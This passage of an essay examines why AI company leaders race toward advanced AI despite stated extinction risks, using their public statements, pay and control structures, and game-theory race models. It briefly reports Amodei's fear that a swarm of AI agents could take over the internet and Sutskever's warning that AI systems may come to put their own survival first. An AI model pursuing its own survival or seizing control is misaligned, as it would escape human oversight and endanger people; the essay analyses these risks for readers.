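In February 2015, several months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark still circulates, for example in Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. Yudkowsky and Soares think lines like this let a speaker sound both visionary and unworried. They may be right, but people also joke about things that frighten them. Altman was more sombre by January 2023, when he told an interviewer that the worst case was "lights out for all of us".

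Altman made his firmest statement against gambling in September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. That weekend he called a risk of extinction "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Asked whether the chance was 10%, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate.

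These answers are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, Altman can't know that he isn't gambling with humanity. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), his solution is that OpenAI shouldn't train or release a model without a credible argument that people can control and monitor it. He could apply this rule without knowing the exact odds, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

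In October Altman seemed to change his tone. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) explains that he meant misuse, scams and hacks. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also said the world should not accept "catastrophic risks", so he wasn't proposing Bankman-Fried's bet, though Tangermann's headline makes it sound that way. He was arguing against Anthropic's call for slower development, and people make the same argument for cars. But a single model can bring both kinds of risk, so a company can't always accept the risk of scams without also accepting the risk of catastrophe.

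Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had stored guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case of disaster, and had land on the California coast that he could fly to. These precautions suggest that he isn't indifferent to death. In 2023, though, he said that such preparations wouldn't help if advanced AI went wrong.

### Elon Musk

In 2014 Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and TechRadar notes that he co-founded OpenAI the next year. In March 2023 he and the other signatories of an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Nevada business records show that he had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched the company afterwards, as Fortune (2023) recounts.

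Musk gave his estimate of 10% to 20% at an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI. He also said AI was "most likely going to be great" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In June 2025 he said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI because he didn't want to make the *Terminator* films real, but had then realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and he preferred being a participant to being a spectator.

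A month later, at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model, Musk said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he also said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

Musk seems to have come closer than any other head of a frontier AI company to saying that the risk is worth taking. But his remark would show a taste for risk only if he also preferred a world with dangerous AI to a world without it, and his words in June suggest that he didn't think he had that choice. Anyone who thinks that dangerous AI is coming regardless might prefer to live long enough to see it, since dying earlier would be no better.

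Curiosity could still make Musk less careful. In the first section's invented example, the cautious chief executive with no rival would launch if death scored above −40, instead of −100 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5). The pleasure of watching would have to make up for more than half the loss of one's life, which seems a lot even for someone as curious as Musk.

Musk's business record is better evidence of boldness. By his own account, he received about $180 million when eBay bought PayPal in 2002, put $100 million into SpaceX, $70 million into Tesla and $10 million into the solar company SolarCity, and had to borrow money for rent. In 2008, when SpaceX and Tesla were both close to bankruptcy, he split his remaining money between them, even though this risked losing both. He has said that at the start he gave each company less than a 10% chance of success. If he remembers correctly, overconfidence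 can't explain these bets. But successful founders have a reason to remember the odds as worse than they judged them to be at the time.

In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, PayPal co-founder Max Levchin recalls Musk playing poker. Musk bet everything on every hand, bought more chips each time he lost, and stopped once he won a hand. This method works for a rich man because he can keep buying chips. SpaceX could likewise survive three failed launches because Musk could pay for a fourth, but nobody could try again after human extinction. Peter Thiel, another PayPal founder, told Isaacson that Musk wants risk for its own sake. Thiel was in the passenger seat in 2000 when Musk crashed an uninsured McLaren sports car.

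Musk is the most likely of these leaders to have a real taste for risk. But Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei has given similar odds for years, usually stating the chance of a good outcome along with the chance of a bad one. In 2023 he said that a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe meant a 75% to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of a very bad outcome and a 75% chance of a very good one, and said that he hated the term "p(doom)".

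In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices could make it very small. He also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Amodei distinguishes his work from gambling much as the managers in March and Shapira's study did. He is surely right that careful training and testing can reduce the danger, but one company controls only part of it. If Anthropic and four other companies each carried an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Cutting Anthropic's risk to 1% would reduce the total only to about 19%. If the other four also cut theirs to 1%, the total would fall to about 5%.

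Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", therefore relies on other companies copying Anthropic's precautions. He says that when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

We also can't infer from Amodei's estimate whether he likes risk unless we know how likely he thinks a catastrophe would be without Anthropic. Someone who put the chance at 25% with Anthropic and 30% without it could dislike risk and still build AI. Amodei does believe that Anthropic can lower the overall risk, but he has an obvious interest in believing so, since otherwise he would have to give up his company.

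In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of those early models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. This forecast is more specific than a 25% chance of things going badly, and people will soon be able to check it.

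Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless", but he thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He worries that authoritarian states would build it first, and he also sees delay as a loss. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases within ten years can want to hurry for that reason, rather than out of greed or a liking for danger.

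Amodei seems fairly cautious with money. Lyall reports in *The AI reckoning* that he said some competitors are "yoloing" their way towards possible bankruptcy, meaning that they spend as if there were no tomorrow. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic buys too little computing power, given how soon he expects extremely capable AI. A leader can be careful about bankruptcy and still accept a risk of catastrophe, just as a bold founder can be careful about physical danger.

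### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Hassabis prefers not to give odds. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he said only that the chance of doom was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. A few weeks earlier on the same podcast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but said he was optimistic. He reasoned that the higher the risk became, the harder humanity would work to reduce it, which assumes that people would see the danger rising in time.

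Hassabis has long argued against the Silicon Valley habit of moving fast and breaking things. At Davos in January 2026 he said that a slower pace would be better for society, and that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. His position matches that of the racer in the first section, who would gladly wait if the others did. His decision to sell DeepMind to Google in 2014 instead of staying independent also suggests caution, since a founder who loved long shots might not have sold.

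Legg gave his range of 5% to 50% in a written interview in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. The question was about badly designed, self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe, so his answer wasn't a forecast for the AI he hoped to build. He also said nobody had a good estimate. A tenfold range is a clear case of ambiguity. A developer who disliked unknown odds would plan for close to 50%, while one who didn't mind them might settle on the middle of the range and carry on.

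According to Yudkowsky and Soares, when Musk warned that machines would destroy humanity, Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. If the account is fair, the survival-stake argument would fail for Page even if he had no appetite for risk, because he wouldn't see humanity being replaced as much of a loss. Page no longer runs Google, but he and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes in its parent company.

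### Mark Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg has talked about AI as a bet more openly than most, but the stake he describes is money. On the *Access* podcast in September 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*), he agreed that AI might be a bubble. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Fortune (2025) reports that he thought missing out on AI was a far greater risk than losing money in a bubble. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, reports that Meta planned to spend $600 billion on American data centres and infrastructure through 2028.

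He fears being too late ("missing the boat") more than making a bad investment ("sinking the boat"), a distinction that Mullins and Forlani borrowed. This doesn't necessarily show a taste for risk. If superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving early, and building too soon would otherwise waste $200 billion, the spending would pay off on average as long as being late cost Meta more than $800 billion (0.8 × 200 / 0.2). Meta was worth nearly $2 trillion at the time, so a cautious executive could reach the same decision. The calculation leaves out any harm that superintelligence might do.

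Zuckerberg seems less worried about such harm than the others. In 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", and he didn't sign the one-sentence May 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg signed it. By July 2025 Zuckerberg had acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

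In an essay in August 2026, he warned that outcomes would be worse for everyone else if too few people controlled superintelligence, and argued that open-source AI was fairer. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, answered that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment", as Fortune (2026) reports. Someone who fears a monopoly more than an accident will want to spread AI widely. But Meta can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if he turns out to have misjudged the danger.

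Mark Zuckerberg's conduct supports a reputation for boldness. He turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook in 2006, when he was 22, and Meta has warned investors about his dangerous hobbies.

### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with *The Guardian*, he warned that if people program the first human-level AIs badly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. He said such systems wouldn't hate humans, but they would be too powerful. He doesn't seem to have said how likely he thinks this outcome is.

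In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever joined the OpenAI board members who voted to remove Altman, but within days he said he regretted it. In 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that it could avoid the pressure to sell products. A year later he said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do. Both plans are attempts to be careful, and a cautious person could be unsure which is safer.

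### Can we believe them?

Leaders may warn about AI to make their products look powerful. Axios reported that when Hubinger gave his 10% estimate in September 2026, many people took it for a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

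Readers also disagreed about an earlier essay. In January 2026 Amodei warned of "real danger" and called the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Quartz thought the essay was partly an attempt to position Anthropic. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejected the idea that he was stoking fear to protect the company and saw a sense of duty. He could have had both motives. The word "inevitable" deserves more suspicion than the warning, because calling the technology inevitable excuses the person building it. Karpf insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

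Warnings and reassurances about AI can both be self-serving. Older statements seem more trustworthy because Altman and Musk were worried about AI before they had AI companies to promote, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that, around 2015, talk of a world-ending danger helped executives raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders. Altman also had a reason to reassure people when he promised not to gamble with humanity, because much of the public feared that week that he was doing so.

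Statements are more credible when the speaker gives something up by making them. Altman called a stock-market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and put it off until at least 2027, although a company can have other reasons to delay a listing. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, argues that at some point a warning has to change what a company does. She notes that the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on the whole industry. Most of his plan did, but he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did.

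Even sincere leaders may not know how they would choose. In the Dutch experiment, people's self-ratings poorly predicted the risks they took for money.

Famous people also talk so much that some of what they say is likely to sound reckless. If one answer in 200 comes out badly, someone who answers 400 questions has about an 87% chance of giving at least one alarming quotation (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰). Journalists and critics will repeat it for years and forget the other answers. Leaders who avoid interviews escape this problem. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has given very few, so there is little to quote for or against him.

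## How do a leader's private gains compare with the personal loss?

AI leaders may not believe what they say about risk, but much of what they stand to gain is on the public record. Most founders and chief executives own shares in their companies, share options or both. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price agreed now. Someone with an option to buy at 100 euros makes 50 euros if the share price rises to 150. If the price falls to 50, they don't use the option and lose nothing.

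Suppose a chief executive holds one such option and can choose between four strategies, each of which leaves the share worth 100 euros on average.

| Strategy | Share price (equal chances) | Average share price | Option pays | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild gamble | 80 or 120 | 100 | 0 or 20 | 10 |
| Bold gamble | 50 or 150 | 100 | 0 or 50 | 25 |
| All or nothing | 0 or 200 | 100 | 0 or 100 | 50 |

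The bolder strategies bring the shareholders nothing extra on average, but the executive's average pay rises with every step.

A founder with ordinary shares also can't lose more financially than the shares are worth, however large the disaster. If an AI company worth $200 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners lose $200 billion and other people bear the rest. People who trust the survival stake expect the founder's fear of death to make up for this limit.

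### Do options make executives gamble?

The table counts only average pay, but most executives dislike risk. A stock option can make them more cautious because it makes their wealth depend more on the share price.

Suppose the share has risen to 120 euros. The executive has 100 euros in savings, and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She can keep the share at 120 or toss a coin that will take it to 90 or 150.

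With one option, playing safe leaves her with 120 euros and a utility of 10.95. The coin toss leaves her with 100 or 150 euros and an average utility of 11.12, so she gambles. With 20 options, playing safe leaves her with 500 euros and a utility of 22.4. The toss leaves her with 100 or 1,100 euros and an average utility of 21.6, so she plays safe, even though the toss still pays more on average.

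Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, found the same effect in a mathematical model of a risk-averse manager. Giving the manager more options made him take less risk, sometimes less than he would have taken with his own money. But as the value of the assets he managed fell towards zero, the risks he took grew without limit. Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that options encourage a risk-averse executive to gamble by capping his losses, but also discourage him by making his wealth swing more.

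We therefore can't tell from theory which effect is stronger. A simple comparison of companies can't settle the question either, because boards may grant more options just when they want more risk. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by using the timing of option grants at large American companies between 1992 and 2010.

Some of these companies gave their chief executive options worth the same amount each year in cycles of about two years, and usually raised the amount when a new cycle began. Shue and Townsend used the length of each executive's previous cycle to predict when the next rise was due. This date was unlikely to coincide with a risky new project except by chance. Other companies gave the same number of options each year, so the value of each grant rose and fell with share prices in the industry, which the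 executive couldn't control. The researchers compared these executives with those whose grants had a fixed value.

Both methods gave similar results. When the value of new options rose by 10%, the volatility of the company's share price rose by 2.8% to 4.2%. For a typical company, that means yearly volatility of about 30% instead of 29%. In years when a new cycle was due but the options didn't increase, volatility didn't change significantly, which suggests that the options caused the rise.

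This is good evidence that options make executives take somewhat more risk, but it is weaker evidence about AI founders. Nearly half of the extra volatility came from more borrowing, which doesn't show a willingness to risk death, and Shue and Townsend found no clear change in investment. New options had three to five times as much effect when they made up a large share of an executive's total options, so someone who already owns billions of dollars' worth of shares may hardly respond to a new grant. The effect appeared to be about twice as large in finance and high technology as elsewhere, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* describes the wider evidence as mixed.

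### A private break-even

To bring death into the calculation, let a leader's present life be worth 1, death 0, and life after winning the AI race 1 + *g*. The leader can make a bet that has a chance *w* of winning and adds a chance *p* of a catastrophe that kills the leader. If neither happens, life goes on as before. The bet is worth

*w*(1 + *g*) + (1 − *w* − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 + *wg* − *p*.

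Not betting is worth 1, so the bet benefits the leader personally whenever the added risk of death (*p*) is less than the chance of winning (*w*) times the improvement in the leader's life from winning (*g*). A leader with a 30% chance of winning a life that is 10% better should accept an added risk of death of up to 3% (0.3 × 0.1).

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a 3% risk means 240 million expected deaths. This figure averages over a 97% chance that the bet kills nobody and a 3% chance that it kills everyone.

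The formula counts only the leader's own death, so those other deaths don't change the limit. It is 3% whether the disaster would kill only the leader or a million people, although in the second case a 3% risk means 30,000 expected deaths. Similarly, a pilot's fear of death protects 200 passengers, but it doesn't make the pilot more careful with them aboard than on a solo flight.

The survival stake can still deter a leader from taking large risks. A leader with a 30% chance of winning who thought the bet added a 10% risk of death would need to expect winning to make life at least a third better (0.1 / 0.3). Few prizes are that good, so private gain alone probably can't explain why someone would knowingly accept such odds. Fear of death is a weaker safeguard when the risk looks small to the leader. A risk of one in 1,000 would be worth taking if winning made life only a third of a percent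 better, but it would still mean 8 million expected deaths worldwide.

The formula assumes that nobody else would cause the catastrophe if this leader held back. A dangerous rival would raise the limit. The formula also assumes that the catastrophe comes at once. If the leader has 40 years left and the catastrophe comes in ten, the leader loses only 30 of those years, or three-quarters, and the limit rises from 3% to 4% (0.03 / 0.75).

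Optimism also raises the risk a leader would accept. If the heads of five companies each believe they have a 40% chance of winning a race that only one can win, they can't all be right, because their chances add up to 200%. If winning would make life 10% better, each would accept a risk of up to 4%. If they knew their chances were equal, each would accept at most 2%.

### Does another billion matter?

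The obvious objection is that *g* may be tiny for people who are already rich. It is hard to think of anything a person would want for themselves that costs more than the first billion dollars can buy. With the chance of winning still at 30%, the limit depends on the prize as follows:

| Winning makes life better by | Highest added risk worth taking | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 2.4 million |
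| 1% | 0.3% | 24 million |
| 10% | 3% | 240 million |
| 50% | 15% | 1.2 billion |

If leaders gain only money, they probably belong near the top of the table, and fear of death should make them fairly careful. But even a purely selfish leader near the top would accept 2.4 million expected deaths.

Anthropic's founders illustrate how little extra money can matter to someone who is already very rich. The company filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the filing that seven co-founders each owned about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Dario Amodei's shares were worth $14.2 billion at the price investors had paid that spring, and about $20 billion at the $83 a share that the Associated Press reported for the listing in November. The extra $6 billion probably made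 little difference to what he can buy.

The co-founders have also promised to give most of their wealth away. Amodei put the figure at 80% in a January 2026 essay, which would leave him about $4 billion of the $20 billion. He had already moved 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his total, into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

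The promise suggests that Amodei and his co-founders aren't mainly after personal luxury. It is weaker evidence that money doesn't influence them, because a donor who wants to fund a cause also has a reason to want the shares to rise. They also made the promise before they had most of the money. All seven planned to sell some shares in the listing, though the filing didn't say how many. The money from those sales would no longer depend on winning the race.

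Sam Altman's case is stranger, because he holds no shares in OpenAI directly and has only a tiny indirect stake through an old investment by Y Combinator (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Altman now regrets this, because he thinks it made people trust him less. He also said there was nothing else he wanted to buy.

Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, points to Altman's many personal investments as a possible source of conflicts of interest. If OpenAI does business with a company he has invested in, he may profit without owning any of OpenAI.

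Altman's lack of shares also affects how we should judge his decision to delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. By waiting, he gave up much less, at least in money, than a founder with $20 billion in shares might have.

### Control without ownership

Leaders like Altman may not be working for money. When an interviewer asked whether he did his job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to true". He added that he had the most interesting and impactful job in the world and wanted to leave a mark.

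Unlike money, power may keep its appeal for someone who already has a lot of it. The head of the first company to build superintelligence might have more influence than any president or monarch in history, and a leader who wants that could put *g* far above 10%. If *g* were 50%, the limit would be 15%. A leader who also hopes that AI will greatly extend their own life could put *g* even higher.

The way these companies distribute votes suggests that their founders care about control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that belongs to a company the seven co-founders set up. The share has no claim on Anthropic's profits, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, although the co-founders own only about 10% of Anthropic.

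Their control is limited because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The co-founders could also want control for the sake of safety, since ordinary shareholders might replace a chief executive who slowed down. We can't tell from the votes alone whether a founder wants power for its own sake or in order to be careful.

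Elon Musk has even more control at SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*, reports that he held 85.1% of the votes and 5.6 billion shares with extra voting rights before the company listed in June. He must still earn 1.3 billion of those shares. The other 4.3 billion were worth about $580 billion at the planned price of $135 a share.

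To earn the 1.3 billion shares, Musk must raise SpaceX's market value to a series of targets. Some of the shares also require him to settle a million people on Mars, and the rest require him to build vast data centres in space. Kirkham (2026) writes in *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger* that Musk would earn none of the shares if he tripled the company's value but got only 500,000 people to Mars. The whole award would be worth $719 billion at the highest target. Gerut's earlier figure was $1.1 trillion, but $719 billion fits the number of shares better.

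This is nominally the most extreme version of the all-or-nothing gamble in the first table, but it may not encourage gambling at all, because if *w* is zero, *w* × *g* is zero however large the prize. SpaceX itself calls the goals "improbable", and a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed gave Musk no chance of reaching them.

But Musk could vote the shares as soon as he received them, and pay experts told Kirkham that control was the real purpose of the award. Musk has said the same about his Tesla award, which shareholders approved in 2025 and which is worth up to $1 trillion. He told investors he worried about building an "enormous robot army" and then losing his job. By November 2026 he hadn't met any of the Tesla targets, and meeting all of them would give him only about 29% of the votes. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla, he would own about 37% of the combined company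 and have 56% of the votes.

### Status and a place in history

Leaders may also want to beat each other, even if they have no use for more money. Suppose a rival will win if a leader stays out of the race, and the humiliation would lower the value of the leader's life from 1 to 0.95. Suppose entering and losing would lower it by the same amount. With the same 30% chance of winning a life worth 1.1, the limit rises from 3% to about 4.7% (0.3 × 0.15 / 0.95).

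Scientific glory is another reward that money can't buy. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Solving intelligence itself would be a greater achievement, but his prize shows that a scientist can win glory with AI that poses no risk of killing everyone.

Unlike power or money, a place in history can outlast the person who earns it, so a soldier or an explorer may accept death in return for lasting fame. But human extinction would leave nobody to remember the person who caused it. A leader who wants to be remembered therefore has more to gain from winning, but would lose that legacy as well as their life if humanity died out.

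### Caring about other people

The calculation so far assumes that the leader is completely selfish, which almost no one is. Suppose a leader has a partner and two children and values each of those three lives as much as their own. A catastrophe would then take four lives that the leader values equally, instead of one, and the highest risk the leader would accept would fall from 3% to 0.75%.

Even slight concern for strangers can lead a leader to refuse a bet that a purely selfish person would take, because there are so many strangers. If the leader values each stranger's life at a billionth of their own, 8 billion strangers count as eight extra lives, and the limit for someone without a family falls to about 0.33% (0.03 / 9). At a millionth, the strangers count as 8,000 lives and the limit is about one in 270,000, which is stricter than the one in 100,000 that bridge engineers aim for.

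But this assumes only the leader gains from winning, while AI leaders say everyone will. If winning made every person's life 10% better, a leader who cared about all 8 billion equally would multiply both the gains and the losses by 8 billion, so the limit would be 3% again. A leader who cares about others can therefore be willing to accept the same risk as a selfish one, provided they really believe in the benefits.

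The limit on acceptable risk depends on whether people could get most of those benefits more safely by waiting. If the average person has 40 years left to live, and a two-year delay would remove the added risk, they would lose only two years of the better life by waiting. Launching now then gains each person a twentieth as much as before, and the limit falls from 3% to 0.15%. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by this calculation he should accept very little danger to save that time. But some people would lose all the benefits by waiting, such as patients who, like his father, die a few years before a cure arrives.

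## Can a disaster that would kill every competitor still fail to deter them?

A selfish leader who would accept a 3% risk of death but not a 10% one is assuming that holding back removes the danger. The racer in the first section would still face the danger after holding back, because a rival would launch an equally dangerous system.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, which he revised in May 2026. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work that people can. Tan is mainly thinking of the United States and China, but the players could also be two companies. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model has five quantities:

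- *V* is the value of the prize.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying.
- *D* is what each player loses in a catastrophe.
- *S* is the follower's share of the prize.
- *π* is the chance that the system is safe.

The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

An unsafe system costs both players *D*, whoever deployed it, so (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both lines. To find out when a player would rather lead than follow, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The catastrophe then cancels out, which leaves

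*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

A player will race for any prize larger than this. Since *D* isn't in the formula, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

The severity of the disaster, *D*, does matter if the player compares leading with a world in which nobody deploys AGI and both payoffs are zero. Leading is then better only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*.

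Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the system has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 2,000 and deploying costs 10. A player will race for any prize above 11.1 (10 / 0.9), although leading has a positive expected value only above 233.3 (210 / 0.9). With a prize of 100, the choice looks like this:

| | If the system is safe (90%) | If it isn't (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
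| Lead | 90 | −2,010 | −120 |
| Let the rival lead | 0 | −2,000 | −200 |

Both players would prefer a world without AGI, but each would rather lose 120 than 200, so they race. Tan calls the range of prizes between 11.1 and 233.3 the "suicide region". If *D* were 20,000, the region would stretch from 11.1 to about 2,233. In this model, a worse catastrophe doesn't make players keener to race, but it makes more of the races they would have entered anyway bad for them.

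The chance of a catastrophe matters slightly more than its size, because nobody collects the prize if the system is unsafe. But even if the chance were 50%, the players would race for any prize above 20.

Even a very timid player would choose to lead, because letting the rival go first means giving up the prize without becoming any safer. Leading is better by 90 if the system is safe and worse by only 10 if it isn't, and a player killed by an unsafe system wouldn't experience that loss.

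Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its threat to retaliate is credible. Waiting is then worth zero instead of −200, so a larger *D* does deter an attack.

### If the rival might hold back

The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Tan doesn't work out the case where the rival might not deploy, but it is easy to add to his model. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. In the example, waiting is then worth −200*q*. Leading is still worth −120, so it is better than waiting only if *q* is above 0.6.

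| Chance that the rival deploys | Smallest prize worth racing for |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.1 |
| 99% | 13.3 |
| 90% | 33.3 |
| 60% | 100 |
| 0% | 233.3 |

The survival stake therefore deters players again as the rival becomes less certain to act, and the severity of the catastrophe matters again too. If *D* were 20,000 and the prize 100, a player should race only if *q* were above 0.96.

The decision to race also depends on the player's character. Someone who minded the catastrophe half as much, with a *D* of 1,000, would race for a prize of 100 if *q* was above 0.2. A rival with a 40% chance of deploying would lead this person to race, but not the more cautious one. If the rival were certain to deploy, both the cautious and the less cautious player would race.

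With several rivals, *q* is the chance that at least one of them deploys. If a company has four rivals and each has an independent 25% chance of deploying, *q* is about 0.68 (1 − 0.75⁴). The company should then race for the prize of 100, even though each rival will probably hold back.

*q* also depends on how long the player would wait. A rival may be almost certain to deploy within five years but unlikely to do so in the next six months, and a company could use those months for safety research. Suppose the research raises the chance that the system is safe to 99%. If the rival has held back, deploying is then worth 69 (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 − 10). With that option, racing now is better only if *q* is above about 0.7.

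Tan accepts the extreme version of this point. He writes that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival couldn't deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore that rival and decide on the merits. But he warns that monitoring could set off a last-minute sprint if one player sees that the other is nearly ready.

He is more pessimistic about "warning shots", or AI disasters that people survive. In his model a warning shot only raises the players' estimates of *D*, which cancels out, so it can't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. This seems too pessimistic, because a disaster could also change what the players expect of each other. A company that sees its rival pause some of its work after an accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer of 2026, has reason to lower its estimate of *q*.

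A company may also be able to lower *q* by slowing down first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the more companies there are, the more each spends on speed. Above a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda's explanation, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), is close to Tan's. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well compete and "hope to be the one that wins".

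But in this model, if one company makes a believable commitment to slow down, its competitors slow down too. The commitment also has to be hard to break. A chief executive's statement that slower would be better doesn't qualify, because the company can carry on as before.

### When both sides would rather wait

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, written for the research organisation RAND, two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by cutting back on safety. The first to develop it receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

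Speeding up against a slow rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 0 and *x* is 20%, so that the gain is 30. A country's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 20: go slowly | 50 | 0 |
| *c* = 20: speed up | 60 | 30 |
| *c* = 40: go slowly | 50 | −20 |
| *c* = 40: speed up | 40 | 10 |

When the shared loss *c* is 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by speeding up whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both went slowly. When *c* is 40, a country that expects its rival to go slowly does better by going slowly too, so mutual restraint is stable and the shared loss can deter both sides.

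The right-hand column shows Tan's result. If the rival speeds up, speeding up is better by 30 however large *c* is, because the country suffers that loss either way. Two countries that each expect the other to speed up will therefore race, even when the danger is enormous.

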